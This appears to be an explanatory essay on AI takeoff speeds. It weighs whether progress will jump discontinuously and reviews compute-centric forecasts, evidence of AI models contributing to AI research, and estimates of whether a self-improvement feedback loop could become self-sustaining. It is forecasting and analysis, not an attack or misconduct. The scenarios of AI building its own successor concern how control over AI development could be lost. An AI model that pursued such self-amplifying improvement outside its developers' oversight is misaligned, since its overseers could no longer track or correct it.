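The effect of the answer also depends on how the question is worded. Ngo's question covers every simple yet powerful change, so missing one for a few years would count as a no, though it would rarely cause a jump. Shah's question is whether developers will keep selecting for useful systems, and a no to that would raise the chance of a jump much more. One person might put the chance of a yes to Ngo's question at 30 per cent, and the chance of a jump at 10 per cent after a yes and 30 per cent after a no. Another might put the chance of a yes to Shah's question at 90 per cent, and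 the chance of a jump at 20 per cent after a yes and 60 per cent after a no. Both would arrive at an overall chance of a jump of 24 per cent.

A low value of *r* can also result from several fairly optimistic judgments. Developers have to recognise that generality is valuable, fund work on it, measure it and find changes that improve it. If each step independently has a 74 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all four is only 30 per cent.

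### How a larger model places the question

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk* was a 2021 project to model the whole dispute as a single network of questions, in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of the answers to others.

It begins with analogies between AI and human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI and current machine learning. Each is evidence about how hard it is to make a mind of roughly human intelligence slightly more intelligent. Christiano's reply is relevant here because it makes the rapid rise of humans weaker evidence that such improvements are easy.

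The next question in the model is whether the last component would act like a missing gear. If it would not, the question after that is how many breakthroughs remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes for simplicity that they are all about the same size. If three remain, the last one closes a third of the gap to human-level AI, but if fifty remain, it closes only 2 per cent.

On the post's provisional scale, up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs count as few. Three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 smaller breakthroughs is an intermediate number, about as many as in the history of AI so far or somewhat more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell listed four breakthroughs that were still needed: understanding language or common sense, learning cumulatively, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own mental activity. His list is hard to place on the scale because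 each item might turn out to be a series of smaller breakthroughs.

In this model, an overhang can't cause a jump on its own, because if developers approach the human level slowly, they use up the spare computing power along the way.

The post's inputs for a jump don't directly include whether developers aim at generality, but their aims still affect the result, because developers who neglect general methods leave more breakthroughs undiscovered and allow more computing power to accumulate. But each step between an analogy and a forecast weakens the evidence. Suppose easy and hard improvements are equally likely at first, and the chance of a jump is 50 per cent if improvements are easy and 20 per cent if they are hard, which makes the overall chance 35 per cent. If the human jump is twice as likely in a world where improvements are easy, observing it raises the forecast to 40 per cent. If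 Christiano's reply reduces that ratio from 2 to 1.2, the forecast is 36 per cent, so accepting his reply lowers it by only about four points.

The project also treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity, which its members acknowledge is a simplification. They imagine a language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, exactly on trend. If the new model can plan over a year instead of a day, it might run a company, whereas the earlier one could do little more than write news articles. The forecast would then be badly wrong about usefulness even though it predicted the accuracy correctly.

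### Smoother progress can come sooner

Developers who optimise well for general intelligence make a jump less likely, but they also tend to reach human-level AI earlier. Suppose AI must gain 100 points to match people. One field finds each improvement as it becomes available and gains 10 points a year. Another overlooks an idea worth 40 points, gains 6 points a year for ten years, then finds the idea and gains the remaining 40 in one year.

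| | Passes 50 points | Reaches 100 points | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field that finds ideas early | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
| Field that overlooks an idea | Year 8.3 | Year 11 | 2.7 years |

In the smoother world, people have almost twice as long to get used to powerful AI, but AI matches humans a year sooner. A government that needs experience with capable systems to write good rules would prefer the smoother world. A research group that can study its safety problem without such systems might prefer the extra year.

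If AI becomes useful earlier, it can also help with AI research earlier, so the chance of a fast explosion may depend on *r*. In the worked example, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the total from 0.65 to 0.54. If the same change raised the chance of an explosion from 0.4 to 0.54, the total would not fall. A higher *r* could also slow an explosion down, because a field that has used its computing power well has less to spare when AI researchers arrive. We don't know which effect is larger, so *r* could matter either less or more than the formula suggests.

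### Fast without a jump

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimated how long takeoff would last if AI capabilities depended continuously on effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with the savings from better algorithms. He measured the calendar time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave these probabilities:

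| Takeoff lasts less than | Main estimate | If AGI needed 100,000 times less computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

He put the chance of takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15 per cent even if there was no discontinuity. If we take his figures at face value, more than half of his probability of such a short takeoff didn't depend on a discontinuity.

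The duration depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20 per cent automation, and on how quickly effective compute grows:

takeoff in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, but he thought it could be as small as 10. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much text, takes roughly ten times the compute to train. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20 per cent of human cognitive tasks even after being optimised for them, a tenfold increase might be enough to close the whole gap. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff and thought it could grow a hundredfold.

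| Gap in effective compute | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |

The comparison with chimpanzees is useful to people who expect a fast takeoff even if Christiano is right about evolution. His reply explains why chimpanzees might be worse at human work than the limits of their brains require, but not how much more computing an AI system needs to go from being somewhat useful to being able to do everything.

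Davidson also gave reasons to expect a long takeoff. People may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating everything. AI may likewise automate 20 per cent of today's tasks by using computers' advantages, such as memory and constant attention, and then struggle with the rest. He gave about a 40 per cent chance that takeoff would last more than five years. He also thought there was a weak tendency for AI to take longer to deploy across the economy than to develop, because of habits, regulation and workers' resistance.

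These estimates date from 2023. Davidson called them far from robust, and he doubted at the time that AI could readily automate even 1 per cent of tasks. He has since studied the feedback from AI to AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Daniel Eth and Davidson estimated in a 2025 study that, with a fixed number of researchers, past software improvements don't make new ones easy enough to find to keep progress accelerating, so some further feedback is needed. In 2026 Davidson and three economists published a general theory of how several such feedback loops combine.

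### AI systems as AI researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that research could speed up sharply even if every underlying trend stays smooth. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running them becomes roughly ten times cheaper and the computing available for it grows 2.5-fold. If these trends continue until AI contributes as much research effort as people do, total effort would be twice human effort at that point, up from about the same as human effort a year earlier, and would reach about 26 times human effort a year later.

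Extra effort brings extra progress only if AI systems can do the whole job, or if people and experiments can keep up with them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, provides evidence about this from CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate was about 20 per cent in 2024, and fifteen months later leading systems had nearly mastered the test.

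Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now struggle to review everything Claude writes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as the limit. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster:

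overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.5 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the project would be less than 1.7 times faster.

OpenAI's researchers are also using AI much more. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's use rose from almost nothing per day in February 2026 to about $600 per day by late August. Willison, a programmer, guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find AI worth using, but it doesn't measure what they discover.

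METR tried to measure discoveries more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, an average of about 4.4 per cent each. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about $2,500 of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then had six AI models try to improve a recent record with a budget of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 per cent. The models made only small contributions.

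*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI R&D to picking apples with a robot. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly and then stops being useful, however many hours it runs. If each new version can reach a little higher, the robot could remain useful. A short burst of progress therefore doesn't show that AI can keep research accelerating.

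### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × extra research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency

The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort increases. It is assumed to be 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so 10 per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 10 per cent more efficient. Points are measured on Epoch AI's capability index. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point, so the last quantity is 6.5.

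The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained about 16 points since coding agents appeared in early 2025. That is about 9 per cent more productivity per point, or more exactly log(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087 in natural logarithms. The strength of the loop is then:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

One extra point of capability leads to another 0.56 of a point through faster research, which leads to another 0.32, and so on. The total approaches about 2.3 points, so the loop amplifies progress, but with smaller gains each round. For each point to lead to at least one more, the strength would have to reach 1, which would require research effort to rise by about 15 per cent per point, or roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

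Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think that the gain per point is increasing. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, at a third of research costs | 0.19 |
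| All of the fourfold gain came during the latest 8 points | 1.13 |
| Better algorithms reduce the computing needed tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

Two of these changes are enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining, and both are hard to rule out. The tenfold figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and productivity may have risen mostly with the latest models, which an average over 16 points would hide. However, combining the tenfold figure with the one-third share for labour brings the strength back down to 0.39. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

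The change from a weak loop to a self-sustaining one could be hard to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When ten patients infect eleven others, the epidemic is growing, but a hospital would hardly notice at first. The paper finds that self-amplifying progress can likewise begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. Laboratories that buy several times as many chips each year can improve their models quickly even when the loop is weak.

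Computing power could also hold the loop back. OpenAI used most of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments, and AI researchers with good ideas would still have to test them. If the best algorithms help mainly at large scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better ideas may have little effect until somebody builds the computers to use them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

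But better AI also earns more revenue, which can strengthen the loop by paying for more computing and data. In the theory Davidson helped develop, several loops can sustain acceleration together even if none could do so alone. If faster research contributed 0.56 and the economic loops contributed another 0.5, the total would exceed 1. The economic loops would be slower, since building a data centre takes much longer than writing a program.

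In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast is about a different event from the survey's, because a system could build its successor alone and still do so no faster than people.

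### A loop that needs only narrow skills

A feedback loop in AI research doesn't require general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. The loop requires only the narrow abilities, so software and mathematics could advance very quickly while AI remained mediocre at running a restaurant.

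AI with narrow skills may also run out of things to improve. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. Progress would be fast at first, then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process too.

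The spurt could instead lead to a much broader advance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. If developers had overlooked that method for years, its discovery could cause the jump in general ability that Ngo worried about. The chance of this depends less on whether human developers seek general methods than on how widely their AI researchers search and whether the laboratory would recognise such a method when it first appeared in a small experiment.
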